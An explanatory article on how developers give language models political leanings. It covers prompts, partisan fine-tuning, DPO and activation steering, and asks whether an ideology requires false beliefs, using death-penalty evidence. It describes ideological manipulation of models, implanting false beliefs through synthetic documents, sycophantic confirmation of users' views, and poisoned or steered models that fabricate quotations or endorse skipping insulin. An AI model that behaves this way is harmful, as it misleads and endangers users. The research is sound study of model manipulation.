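# Can AI systems be built to reproduce contested political views, and what makes their answers correct?

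## What does it mean for an AI system to reproduce a contested view?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small chunk. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on these models, and people ask them about subjects like abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The answers often express contested views, which are claims or outlooks that large, informed groups in a society dispute along political or ideological lines. People who hold one contested view often hold certain others. For example, someone who thinks the death penalty is just will often also think that it deters murder and that courts rarely convict the innocent, though none of these beliefs follows from the others. A worldview is a combination of this kind, made up of factual claims, value judgements and habits of emphasis.

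Developers can make a model speak from a worldview, deliberately or by accident. Whether its answers are wrong depends on the standard used to judge them. An answer is accurate if what it states agrees with the best available evidence. Correctness is broader. It means meeting whatever standard people use when they call an answer right, which may include values as well as evidence.

### How a model gets its dispositions

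Training begins with a huge amount of text, which Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, describes as more or less the whole web, plus books, code and academic papers. One openly published collection, Dolma, contains three trillion tokens (roughly, chunks of words), 85.3% of them from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages. During this stage, called pretraining, the model only learns to predict the next token. The more common a pattern is in the text, the more common it becomes in the model's output.

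The result is a base model, which can continue a union leaflet or a libertarian blog post about equally well, depending on how the text starts. It has no single outlook, but its mix of views isn't neutral, because it reflects who writes a lot online and what the developer chose to include. For example, Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early model, on Wikipedia up to six times more than on other datasets because it considered Wikipedia higher quality. That choice is reasonable, but it also gives Wikipedia's editors extra weight on every political subject they cover.

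The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. For a chatbot, these are written dialogues in which a user asks something and an assistant answers well. The model is still trained to predict the next word, but on text that people picked with a purpose. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes this as the stage that builds "the thing that actually talks to you". If every sample answer about gun control politely declines to take a side, the model will learn to decline.

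Developers then usually add a training stage based on human comparisons. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their picks by giving each answer a score. In the usual formula, if the two answers score a and b, the chance that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). That chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when the first answer leads by two points. The developer then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind this method, describes the sequence as standard, though a popular shortcut skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs.

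The scores in that formula track what raters liked, not what is true, so if raters prefer a comfortable answer to an accurate one, training pushes towards comfortable answers. The developer's instructions to raters therefore matter a great deal. According to Snoswell, xAI, the company behind Grok, instructed its human "AI tutors" to look out for "woke ideology". Anthropic also uses rewards to shape the political behaviour of its model, Claude. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company rewards answers that come closer to a written list of traits, one of which is that nobody should be able to identify Claude as conservative or liberal. A reward model has a political lean if it shows a measured tendency towards one side relative to a stated reference point. Researchers can check for this by giving the model matched left-wing and right-wing statements and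 comparing the scores, as Fulay, Brannon and colleagues did in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024).

The last method, writing a system prompt, needs no training. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Anthropic reports that it can substantially affect Claude's political answers but isn't foolproof. It is also quick to change, and xAI was rewriting Grok's prompts daily when Snoswell wrote about them. Companies that build products on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. Phrases like "Claude's politics" or "ChatGPT's politics" are always a little imprecise, because the same underlying model can lean differently under a different prompt.

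### Describing, arguing, asserting and confirming

A model can describe a contested view, such as the claim that the death penalty deters murder, by reporting that many people believe it and explaining why. Anthropic's standard for such descriptions is the "Ideological Turing Test", which a description passes if people who hold the view would recognise it as their own. The description is inaccurate only if it misreports what people think. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's public statement of how Claude should behave, uses tarot as an example. Claude can explain what a card means without vouching for fortune-telling, because the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice of tarot.

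A model can also argue the claim on request. If a user asks for a persuasive essay in favour of executions, the constitution classes the essay as a "performative assertion", which both sides know is not a direct expression of the speaker's own view, and so not as a lie. OpenAI's rule is similar. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's account of its own behaviour guidelines, describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that a user can override only with an explicit instruction, so that any shift in factual stance is open. These rules protect the person who asked from being misled, but they do less for a stranger who later finds the essay on a website with no sign of the request. Anthropic treats that sort of problem under its rules on harm, separately from honesty.

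A model can also assert a view by default, as when a user asks a plain question and the model answers, unprompted, that the death penalty deters murder, or that it is barbaric. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) calls the overt version "personal political expression", in which the model presents political opinions as its own. A subtler version is selective emphasis, which means choosing true statements that together give a misleading picture, for instance by citing every study that found executions save lives and none of the others. OpenAI notes that this slant can appear "even when individual facts are correct", and Anthropic's constitution lists selective emphasis among the forms of deception Claude should avoid. When OpenAI tested its models on about 500 political questions, opinions in the model's own voice and one-sided coverage were among the most common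 forms of bias. OpenAI wrote that test and graded it with one of its own models, so the categories are probably more useful than the scores.

Finally, a model can confirm a view that the user already holds, such as by agreeing with a user who writes that executions obviously deter murderers. This is a typical case of sycophancy, which means changing an answer to match what the user seems to believe or want. OpenAI's test also looks for a stronger form called "user escalation", where the reply amplifies the user's political stance.

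People often say that a chatbot "validates" an ideology such as socialism. They may mean that it asserts socialist views to everyone who asks, or that it confirms whatever view a user already holds, agreeing with socialists and nationalists alike. A chatbot of the second kind needn't have any political lean. A screenshot of a model agreeing with a user who has already stated an opinion therefore tells us very little about how it would answer anyone else.

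### Four kinds of disputed claim

The death penalty is a useful example because a single argument about it usually contains several kinds of claim, and evidence can help settle some kinds more than others.

**A settled fact that some dispute.** US courts have sentenced innocent people to death. Oklahoma sentenced Ronald Williamson to death in 1988, and DNA testing cleared him in 1999. By September 2026 the Death Penalty Information Center, which tracks US capital cases, had counted 203 exonerations from death row since 1973. Only about 17% of those cases have DNA evidence, but that is still roughly 35 people.

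It is harder to say how often innocent people are sentenced to death. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, followed the 7,482 people sentenced to death in the US between 1973 and 2004. By the end of that period, 117 of them, or 1.6%, had been exonerated. But courts reduce many death sentences to life in prison, and lawyers and judges then mostly stop looking for mistakes, so the exoneration rate drops to about one eighth of what it was. Using survival analysis, a statistical method for people who drop out of observation at different times, the researchers estimated that at least 4.1% would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed under threat of execution.

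Some prominent judges have dismissed the risk of convicting innocent people. Judge Learned Hand in 1923 called the innocent man convicted "an unreal dream", and in 2006 Justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%. Gross and colleagues call Scalia's figure silly because it divides known exonerations, nearly all from a small subset of murder and rape cases, by all felony convictions in the country, including those for car theft. More recently, Sharp, in *The 4.1% "Innocent" on Death Row*, has attacked the 4.1% estimate for relying on the Center's list of exonerations, which Sharp considers misleading. That objection concerns the rate, whereas the claim that courts have condemned innocent people needs only one solid case, and there are many. If a model described this claim only as "debated", its answer would show false balance, presenting two positions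 as equally supported when the evidence favours one.

Some contested views concern an open empirical question, such as whether the death penalty deters murder. That question has a true answer, but nobody has established it. The standard review, the National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), concluded that more than three decades of research were "not informative" about whether capital punishment lowers homicide rates, raises them or has no effect.

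The committee gave three reasons. First, policymakers need to know whether execution deters murder more than a long prison sentence would, but none of the studies accounted for the severity of prison sentences. A state that executes more people may also impose longer prison sentences, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of executions. Second, the studies had no credible account of how potential murderers judge the risk of execution. Only 15% of the people sentenced to death since 1976 had been executed, and few potential murderers probably calculate those odds. Third, no one can observe what a state's homicide rate would have been under a different law, so the studies' results depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions about it.

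The committee insisted that a lack of evidence favours neither side, so "research shows executions save lives" and "research shows executions don't deter" are both inaccurate. Advocates find it hard to stick to this position. In a 2026 summary, the Death Penalty Information Center quotes the committee's conclusion accurately, but under the heading "Studies Consistently Debunk Assertions that the Death Penalty Deters Homicide", which is much stronger than anything the committee wrote. The same summary cites a survey in which 9% of criminologists agreed that the death penalty significantly reduces homicides. Expert opinion therefore seems to lean further against deterrence than the reviewed evidence does, and a careful answer would report both the opinion and the evidence.

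Later studies haven't settled the question. Stephen Oliphant examined four states that halted executions and found no evidence of a deterrent effect, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. An Australian historical study, covered in Echo Live's *Long prison sentences are as effective as the death penalty* (2025), estimated that capital punishment had cut homicides by 7.6%, but found long prison terms just as effective. Supporters of the death penalty could cite the first finding, and opponents the second. The committee asked whether execution adds anything to a long sentence. Both studies suggest it doesn't, but two studies are a weak basis for confidence.

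**A classification in evaluative words.** Whether the death penalty is cruel depends partly on facts, such as how much pain an execution causes and how long prisoners wait for it. But two people can agree on all of those facts and still disagree about whether "cruel" is the right word, because it carries a judgement about how much suffering is too much. American judges have had to apply the word because the US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual" punishments. According to Death Penalty Focus' *The number of death row exonerations in the U.S*, the Supreme Court found in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972) that the death penalty fell under the ban. *Furman* struck down the penalty as states then applied it, and after states rewrote their laws, the Court let executions resume in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976). The justices in both cases disagreed among themselves, and better data on executions would not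 have made them all agree.

A **value judgement** is a claim about what is good, right or fair, which evidence alone does not settle. People who believe that murderers deserve death, or that the state must never kill a prisoner, can keep that belief whatever they learn about whether executions deter murder. Evidence still matters, and a 4.1% error rate ought to trouble a supporter, but how much it should trouble them is also a question of values. The National Research Council committee expressly left the moral arguments aside. Philosophers disagree about whether calling a value judgement correct can mean anything more than "I agree with it".

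### Two opposed theses

A model could conceivably take one side of a contested issue and still get the facts right. For example, two models could be fine-tuned to speak as supporters of the death penalty. One generates arguments based on what murderers deserve, while acknowledging that courts have condemned innocent people and that the deterrent effect is unknown. The other generates arguments that deny the wrongful convictions and treat deterrence as proven. Both reproduce the same contested view, but only the second gets its facts wrong. A model fine-tuned to oppose the death penalty could make the same kind of error by claiming that research has disproved deterrence. What training produces in practice is a separate question, and people have made two opposite predictions about it.

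One thesis is that removing "political correctness" makes a model more truthful. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, asked users of X to supply facts for Grok that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 the Trump administration was intensifying its own campaign against what it called "woke AI". The thesis has some merit. If raters mark down true statements they find offensive, a model will learn to avoid those statements, and removing the penalty should bring them back. But this works only if the penalty was suppressing true statements and whatever replaces it doesn't introduce new errors.

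The opposite thesis is that giving a model a partisan outlook makes it less truthful. Snoswell's accusation that Musk is "claiming objectivity while programming subjectivity" is mainly about honesty, but it also suggests a worry about accuracy. People who share political values tend to share factual mistakes too, so a developer who trains a model on the values of the left or the right may also teach it that side's common mistakes. The main question is whether a model can learn the values without the mistakes.

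The two theses could both be true, if removing one taboo corrects some answers while adding a partisan outlook makes others less accurate, or both false, if political lean and accuracy are largely unrelated. A fair test has to score settled facts and open empirical questions separately from value judgements; otherwise, a grader who dislikes a model's politics will count them as errors.

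## How is a model made to argue from one ideology?

Developers can push a model towards one side in five main ways. The easiest two, instructions and worked examples, change only the text the model reads before it answers. Fine-tuning and preference training change the model itself. Researchers can also leave the model as it is and alter the numbers that pass through it while it writes.

### Instructions and worked examples

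The simplest method is a system prompt that tells the model to answer as a left-wing or right-wing person would. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, tested this with 200 yes-or-no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom. They compared each model's answers under the two prompts. Most models, including GPT-4.1, changed few answers. Adding a list of positions on nine issues, such as gun control and immigration, to the prompt made little difference.

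Worked examples had a larger effect. In the user's message, before the test question, the researchers put four political questions already answered from one side (for instance, "yes" to abolishing the death penalty). Answers shifted substantially, mostly on economic questions, and the shift grew steadily as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

Some of that movement was an illusion, though. When the researchers reworded the test questions so that "yes" meant the opposite, a model that had taken on an ideology should have swapped its yeses and noes. Most models moved in the wrong direction, perhaps because their training data included similar questionnaires. Only Gemma 2 and two OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, kept shifting in the expected direction. In a final round with both wordings and six languages, the two GPT-5 models adapted in every language, while Llama 3.3, which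 is much larger than most of the others, barely moved in English.

Bianchi and colleagues conclude that newer frontier models reliably adapt to an assigned ideology and that older or smaller ones don't. The trend is probably right, but the evidence for newer models comes from two models made by one company, and Gemma 2 was among the smallest models they tested. One-word answers may also understate what a system prompt can do, judging by the effects of system prompts on Claude and Grok.

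### Fine-tuning on partisan answers

With supervised fine-tuning on answers written from the desired side, the change stays after the prompt is gone.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They had GPT-4 write about 6,000 opinion questions on six topics, starting from Pew Research Center survey questions, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from one side of one topic.

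The lean spread to topics outside the training data. Before training, GPT-4 classed 83% of Llama-2-7B's answers about the economy as left-leaning and 17% as right-leaning. After the model was trained on right-leaning answers about gender and sexuality, those shares were 11% and 70%, even though the researchers had filtered out training questions that touched on the economy. GPT-3.5's answers shifted even more.

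The training didn't require much data. Training Llama-2-7B on a hundred right-leaning answers about gender pushed it well to the right on the economy and race, though it barely moved on immigration. A thousand partisan answers still had a substantial effect when the researchers mixed them into about 52,000 ordinary ones. Those partisan answers made up only about 2% of the dataset, which a developer could easily overlook, so such a shift could happen by accident.

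To check whether the models had only picked up partisan phrases that GPT-4 recognises, the researchers used the Political Compass, a 62-question test with its own scoring, and then a second judge, Claude 3 Sonnet. Both showed the same shifts. I worry more about the prompt they used to collect answers, which asked for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology", although neutral was an option.

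The scores therefore show which side a model picks when a prompt invites it to pick one, not how often it would take a side without being asked. In later work that goes beyond two sides, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos built a dataset that runs from Progressive-Left to Conservative-Right.

### Style without politics

Fine-tuning a model on text with no political content can still change the political views it expresses. In one experiment, a researcher had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. The same model rated almost all of the rewritten excerpts as politically neutral, and more of the rest as left-wing than right-wing. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the Political Compass. Replacing half of the rewritten text with Wallace's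 original prose weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

This probably happens because Trump's style and opinions appear together so often in pretraining text that training on one also teaches the other. If so, the effect may be much weaker for a style that doesn't belong to a famous politician. Another possible explanation is that models can sometimes pass traits to closely related models through text that looks unrelated to those traits, and here one OpenAI model wrote the training text for another. Repeating the experiment with another company's model as the rewriter would help distinguish between these explanations.

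### Preference training

Supervised fine-tuning only gives a model answers to imitate, whereas preference training also gives it answers to avoid. The shortcut that skips the reward model is called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l. Training reduces a number called the loss, averaged over all the examples:

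loss = −log σ( β · log[π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − β · log[π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)] )

- **π(w|x)** is the probability that the model in training writes answer w in reply to prompt x, and π(l|x) is the same for answer l.
- **π_ref** is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this training. Each ratio therefore measures how much training has raised or lowered an answer's probability.
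- **β** is a positive number that the developer chooses. A higher β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.
- **σ** is the curve that predicts raters' choices from reward scores, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 1.
- **log** is the natural logarithm.

The formula follows from the older method. If a developer maximises reward but penalises drift from the reference model, the best possible model gives each answer y the probability π_ref(y|x) · e^(r/β) / Z, where r is the answer's reward and Z depends only on the prompt. Solving for r gives β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] plus a term containing Z. Raters' predicted choices depend only on the difference between two rewards, so the Z terms cancel and no separate reward model is needed. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the penalty for drift remains implicitly, through the reference model.

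In one pair from *PoliTune* (2024), an early attempt to give models an ideology this way, the prompt asks for an analysis of President Biden's impact on the American economy and society. The preferred answer describes "a multitude of devastating consequences" and the rejected one "a multitude of positive consequences".

Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training makes the critical answer ten times more likely and the favourable answer ten times less likely, the logarithms become 2.30 and −2.30. With β at 0.1, as in *PoliTune*, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × (2.30 + 2.30) = 0.46. Since σ(0.46) is about 0.61, the loss falls to about 0.49.

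The developer can reverse the ideology by swapping the labels, without changing the prompt, the two answers or the code. When the favourable answer becomes the preferred one, the expression becomes −0.46 and the same model has a loss of 0.95. Training can then reduce the loss by making praise of Biden more likely and criticism of him less likely.

The formula contains only four probabilities, β and a label for each answer, so none of its terms represents whether an answer is true. Rafailov and colleagues note that a model shouldn't assert a misconception half the time just because half of people believe it. As with a reward model, DPO can prevent this only if the labels favour the correct answer.

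In PoliTune, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda trained versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B to lean right or left. They took right-leaning posts from Truth Social and left-leaning posts from Reddit. A larger model, Llama3-70B, filtered the posts and wrote matching questions and opposed answers. This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples for ordinary fine-tuning, plus 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning preference pairs for DPO. Training adjusted only a small set of added parameters and ran on a single graphics processor.

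GPT-4 then scored the models' answers from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). Llama3-8B came close to 20 after ordinary fine-tuning on the right-leaning examples, and DPO also moved the models in the intended directions. But the scores come from five prompts, two of them identical, and the results were uneven. One Mistral model with left-leaning training described itself as a libertarian and then trailed off into "can't afford it". The DPO models wrote more coherently, probably because they were trained on text from Llama3-70B rather than social media posts.

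Some of the training pairs also taught more than a political outlook. In one right-leaning pair, the preferred answer names Fox News and Breitbart as reliable sources, while the rejected answer recommends cross-checking several outlets and using fact-checking websites, which conservatism doesn't require anyone to stop doing. A left-leaning DPO model, arguing against the death penalty, claimed that it "fails to deter crime", which the National Research Council's review doesn't support. A developer could instead use only factually defensible answers, as researchers have done with economics questions.

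### Steering from the inside

As a model processes text, it turns each token into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can read these numbers to see how a model represents politics, and change them to shift what it writes.

A political lean may spread between topics partly because some neurons, the small units inside a model, affect its answers on all of them. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four models on each of Chen and colleagues' six topics. They then looked for the neurons whose activations differed most between the two versions. Some stood out on all six topics ("general political neurons") and others only on particular topics. When they copied the general neurons' activations from a right-leaning version into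 the original model, its answers moved right on every topic. Copying the activations of neurons specific to one topic mostly affected answers on that topic alone.

The general neurons made up about 4.35% of the total and the topic-specific ones about 0.65%. These figures add up to 5% because the researchers chose that cut-off, so they don't measure how much of a model is political. Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread to other topics, while freezing random neurons didn't. The paper reports a reduction of about 20%, but in its results for Llama-3.1-8B the average error score fell by about a third, from 0.63 to 0.42. Most of the spread remained in either case, so these neurons can't fully explain it.

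Other researchers look for a direction in a model's activations that runs from liberal to conservative. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three models to write statements as each of 552 US politicians. They then fitted linear formulas that used the activations to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a standard measure of ideology based on voting records. For politicians left out of the fitting, the best formulas' predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the scores. The same formulas also predicted the slant of news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, which suggests that the models had not simply memorised politicians' scores.

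To steer a model, the researchers add a multiple of this direction to its activations at every token:

new activation = old activation + α · s · θ

Here θ is the direction, s is the usual spread of activations along it, and α sets the strength. A negative α makes the text more liberal and a positive one more conservative. This worked to some degree on all nine issues they tried, from abortion to free speech, but the text became incoherent when α went above 30 or below −30. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since steered eight open models with vectors for more specific political concepts.

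Steering can also produce falsehoods. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B. When steered left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with a promise of fairer, universal coverage. When steered right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed a quotation and a specific tax increase to a real Republican congressman. Tam could find no source for the quotation, and steering left produced similar fabrications. Steering was also imprecise, since the model still argued against repealing Obamacare when steered right.

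A single direction also does not control all of a model's political behavior. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Tianyi Zhang (2025) steered three models on different tasks. Llama-2-7B labelled most of 240 policy statements conservative when steered left and liberal when steered right. Llama-3.1-8B often did the reverse. When Zhang asked the models to vote as a liberal, they overwhelmingly chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump, whichever way they were steered.

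### Playing a role or changing the default

A system prompt can make a model play a conservative role, but its usual answers return when the prompt is removed. Fine-tuning a model on conservative answers may change its defaults, so that people get conservative answers without asking for them. The distinction is about what triggers the answers, not what the model "really" believes. The neutral assistant is also a character produced by fine-tuning, and a model with conservative defaults can still write a liberal essay on request.

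The most direct test is to start a new conversation without a system prompt and ask a plain question. Users of a consumer chatbot usually can't remove its system prompt, so this test requires more direct access to the model. Without that access, even moderate answers are hard to interpret, because *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that models told to act as centrists answer much as they do with no role.

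A tester should also cover topics that were absent from the training data, and ask each question in both directions, since Bianchi and colleagues found that a single wording can create the appearance of a shift where there is none. The tests should include tasks that don't call for an opinion. When Tianyi Zhang asked Llama-2-7B to rewrite statements neutrally, steering still tilted the results, and one leftward rewrite about transgender rights added a reference to "systemic oppression". A similar tilt in an unprompted, unsteered model would suggest that the model is slanted by default.

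Another useful test is to tell the model to argue for the other side and see how easily it changes. *Beyond the Surface* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) treats this "steerability" as one sign of "ideological depth", meaning how robust and complex a model's internal political representations are. An easily reversed lean may be shallow, but the model could still show it by default.

*Persona Perspectives* (2026) found that prompting alone, by asking a model to adopt a liberal or conservative perspective, reorganises how the model represents common English words, mainly in the second half of its layers. A tester who finds a conservative pattern in those layers' activations therefore still has to check whether a prompt caused it.

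## Does giving a model an ideology require training it to make mistakes?

Whether a model can learn one side's values without its factual mistakes depends on which parts of the worldview the developer teaches:

1. A worldview combines factual claims, value judgements and habits of emphasis.
2. Training a model to affirm a false factual claim trains it to make a mistake.
3. Training a model to affirm a value judgement, or to dwell on some true facts more than others, doesn't require it to affirm any false factual claim.
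4. So giving a model a worldview requires training it to make mistakes only where that worldview includes false factual claims.

Premise 3 is the easiest to attack. Some philosophers think that value judgements can be mistaken, and a text can mislead people by what it emphasises, even if it contains no false sentences.

The conclusion also leaves open what belongs to a worldview. Many people who want lower taxes believe tax cuts pay for themselves, but someone can drop that belief and still want lower taxes because they think people are entitled to keep what they earn. A developer could train a model on that version and leave out the false claim. This wouldn't work for an outlook that consists mostly of a factual claim. A model that accepts that astronauts walked on the Moon can't speak for people who think NASA faked the landings. Most political outlooks are more like support for lower taxes,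 because people could give up a few false beliefs and still hold them.

### Each side says the other needs falsehoods

A common complaint on the right is that "woke" training teaches a model to lie. *Elon Musk's Chatbot Can Be 'Non-Woke' Or Truthful, Not Both* (Lee, 2025) reports that when the commentator Jordan Peterson complained about Grok's "woke" answers, Musk blamed the training data, replying that Grok had learned from an internet "overrun with woke nonsense".

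Lee, a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, argues instead that a developer can keep a model "non-woke" only by limiting or spinning its knowledge, because a model trained on credible research will answer that climate change is real and vaccines work. The economist Paul Krugman, in *The Road to MechaHitler*, goes further and claims that the only way to move Grok right was to get it to accept conspiracy theories. His examples of right-wing falsehoods are climate change denial and the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves.

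Training a model to deny climate change does train it to make a mistake. But a conservative can accept climate science and still oppose a carbon tax, and Krugman's argument doesn't rule out training a model to express that position. His argument applies only to a conservatism that includes climate denial, which is how he sees today's Republican Party. The complaint about "woke" training also overlooks positions that don't require factual errors. A model can be trained to generate arguments that governments should do more to reduce racial inequality without denying any statistic about crime or test scores.

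Lee's examples show how easily a contested claim can be grouped with settled ones. Lee lists the "measurable benefits" of diversity programmes for companies and societies alongside the effectiveness of vaccines, but the claim about diversity programmes is much vaguer and less settled. A developer who trained a model to state both with equal confidence would be teaching it a left-wing overstatement.

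In one well-known case, a progressive value did lead a model to misrepresent history. In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot generated images of female popes and Black Nazis. Lee explains that Google had adjusted the system so that a request for a picture of a lawyer wouldn't always produce a white man. Google apologised, and Musk and others on the right treated the episode as proof that Silicon Valley was putting ideology into AI.

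Google's aim rested on a value judgement, which conflicts with no fact when the picture is of an imaginary lawyer, since a lawyer can be of any race or sex. But popes and Nazi soldiers are historical groups, and applying the same rule to them misrepresented who belonged to them. Google could have served the same purpose without this error by applying the rule only to invented, present-day people.

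Right-leaning instructions can go wrong in the same way. xAI told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and Lee connects this to an answer from Grok that expressed doubt that the Nazis murdered six million Jews. xAI blamed a programming error. Whatever the cause, a person can distrust the mainstream media without doubting the Holocaust.

### A test with defensible answers

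In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) taught models an economic outlook while trying to avoid teaching them falsehoods. They wrote 200 technical questions, such as what determines the best tax base. Claude Opus 4 answered each question three times in dry academic prose, once from a school of economics that trusts markets, once from a school that sees more need for government intervention, and once as a balanced textbook would. On the tax question, the right-leaning answer favours low rates and taxes on consumption, the left-leaning answer favours progressive taxes on income and wealth, and the balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness.

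The researchers told Claude to leave out political parties, politicians and culture-war topics. They then checked that every answer was factually defensible, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

The political slant of the models' answers shifted well beyond economics. A judge model scored their answers on ten other topics, from criminal justice to cultural taste, between 0 (right) and 1 (left). Right-leaning and left-leaning training each moved the average score 0.20 from that of the original GPT-4.1, in the direction of the training. Answers to questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

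A multiple-choice version of the test, which needed no judge, showed the same pattern. The original model picked the left-coded option 70% of the time, compared with 42% after right-leaning training and 86% after left-leaning training. Chen and colleagues had already seen opinions spread from one topic to others, but they trained on openly partisan answers.

Graham and colleagues checked for general damage with GSM8K, a test of school-level maths word problems. They also wrote 40 prompts in which a user describes a dangerous delusion or plan, such as cutting down on insulin, and had a judge score how firmly each model pushed back, from 0 to 1. They used two sets of 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing or left-wing views, and scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1.

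For contrast, the researchers trained another copy of the model on 100 deliberately false answers about food safety. One answer claimed that food that looks vibrant and smells fresh is usually fine, however long it has been left out. The table shows the results for these models and some others from the same experiment.

| Training data | GSM8K | Pushback on delusions | Extremity, right-wing prompts | Extremity, left-wing prompts |
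|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 94.6% | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Economics, right-leaning | 94.1% | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 94.5% | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Economics, balanced | 94.8% | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Musical taste, right-coded | 95.5% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Food safety, accurate | 94.2% | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Food safety, accurate but in a "wellness" tone | 94.5% | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
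| Food safety, false | 78.4% | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Supplement marketing, true but selective | 95.5% | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The first two columns fit the argument well. All three economics models stayed within a point of the original on GSM8K, and the two partisan ones pushed back on delusions slightly more than the original did. Training on false food-safety answers lowered the GSM8K score by 16.2 points and pushback from 0.74 to 0.10. When a user mentioned skipping insulin in the belief that "blocked chakras" cause type 1 diabetes, the model trained on those answers replied that the pancreas "remembers its true ancient function" once the body's energy flows freely.

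Pushback also fell after training on some sets of accurate answers. Accurate food-safety advice in the style of a wellness magazine cut it to 0.58. A set of 62 right-leaning answers to practical finance questions cut it to 0.51, while it was 0.73 after training on the left-leaning equivalents. Lower pushback therefore isn't a reliable sign of false training data, although no other set brought it close to 0.10.

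It is also somewhat uncertain how defensible the economics answers were, because the researchers judged this themselves. The right-leaning answer about taxes includes the claim that high rates on capital and high earners "often reduce revenue". If so, cutting those rates would often raise revenue, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that tax cuts rarely pay for themselves. A panel of economists from both sides might have removed a few sentences like this.

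The bigger problem is that GSM8K tests arithmetic, and a model can do arithmetic well while getting political facts wrong. A better test would measure each model's accuracy on settled facts that one side or the other tends to deny.

### How deeply a false fact can sink in

Researchers have studied false beliefs more directly by implanting them one at a time. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents as if a false claim were true. Researchers then train another model on them as ordinary text. Safety researchers use this method to study how a model would behave if it believed something false about its situation.

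In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 documents for each. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it would abandon the claim when challenged.

The models kept affirming most of the claims even when the researchers told them that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. In debates with a second model, they often defended the claims and cited supporting details from the invented documents. Letting a reasoning model reason for longer made almost no difference.

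The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world. One model learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. It applied this false law to physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. Slocum and colleagues could also usually detect implanted falsehoods from the model's activations, except for the most plausible ones, such as invented details of recent news.

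Many partisan falsehoods are plausible. A wrong figure for crimes by immigrants or shootings by police doesn't contradict anything basic, so a developer who trained a model on it could probably get the model to defend it when challenged. But pretraining text contains far more argument about crime statistics than about cake temperatures, which might make beliefs about crime harder to replace. Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated facts, and note that connected systems of belief, or beliefs about values, may behave differently.

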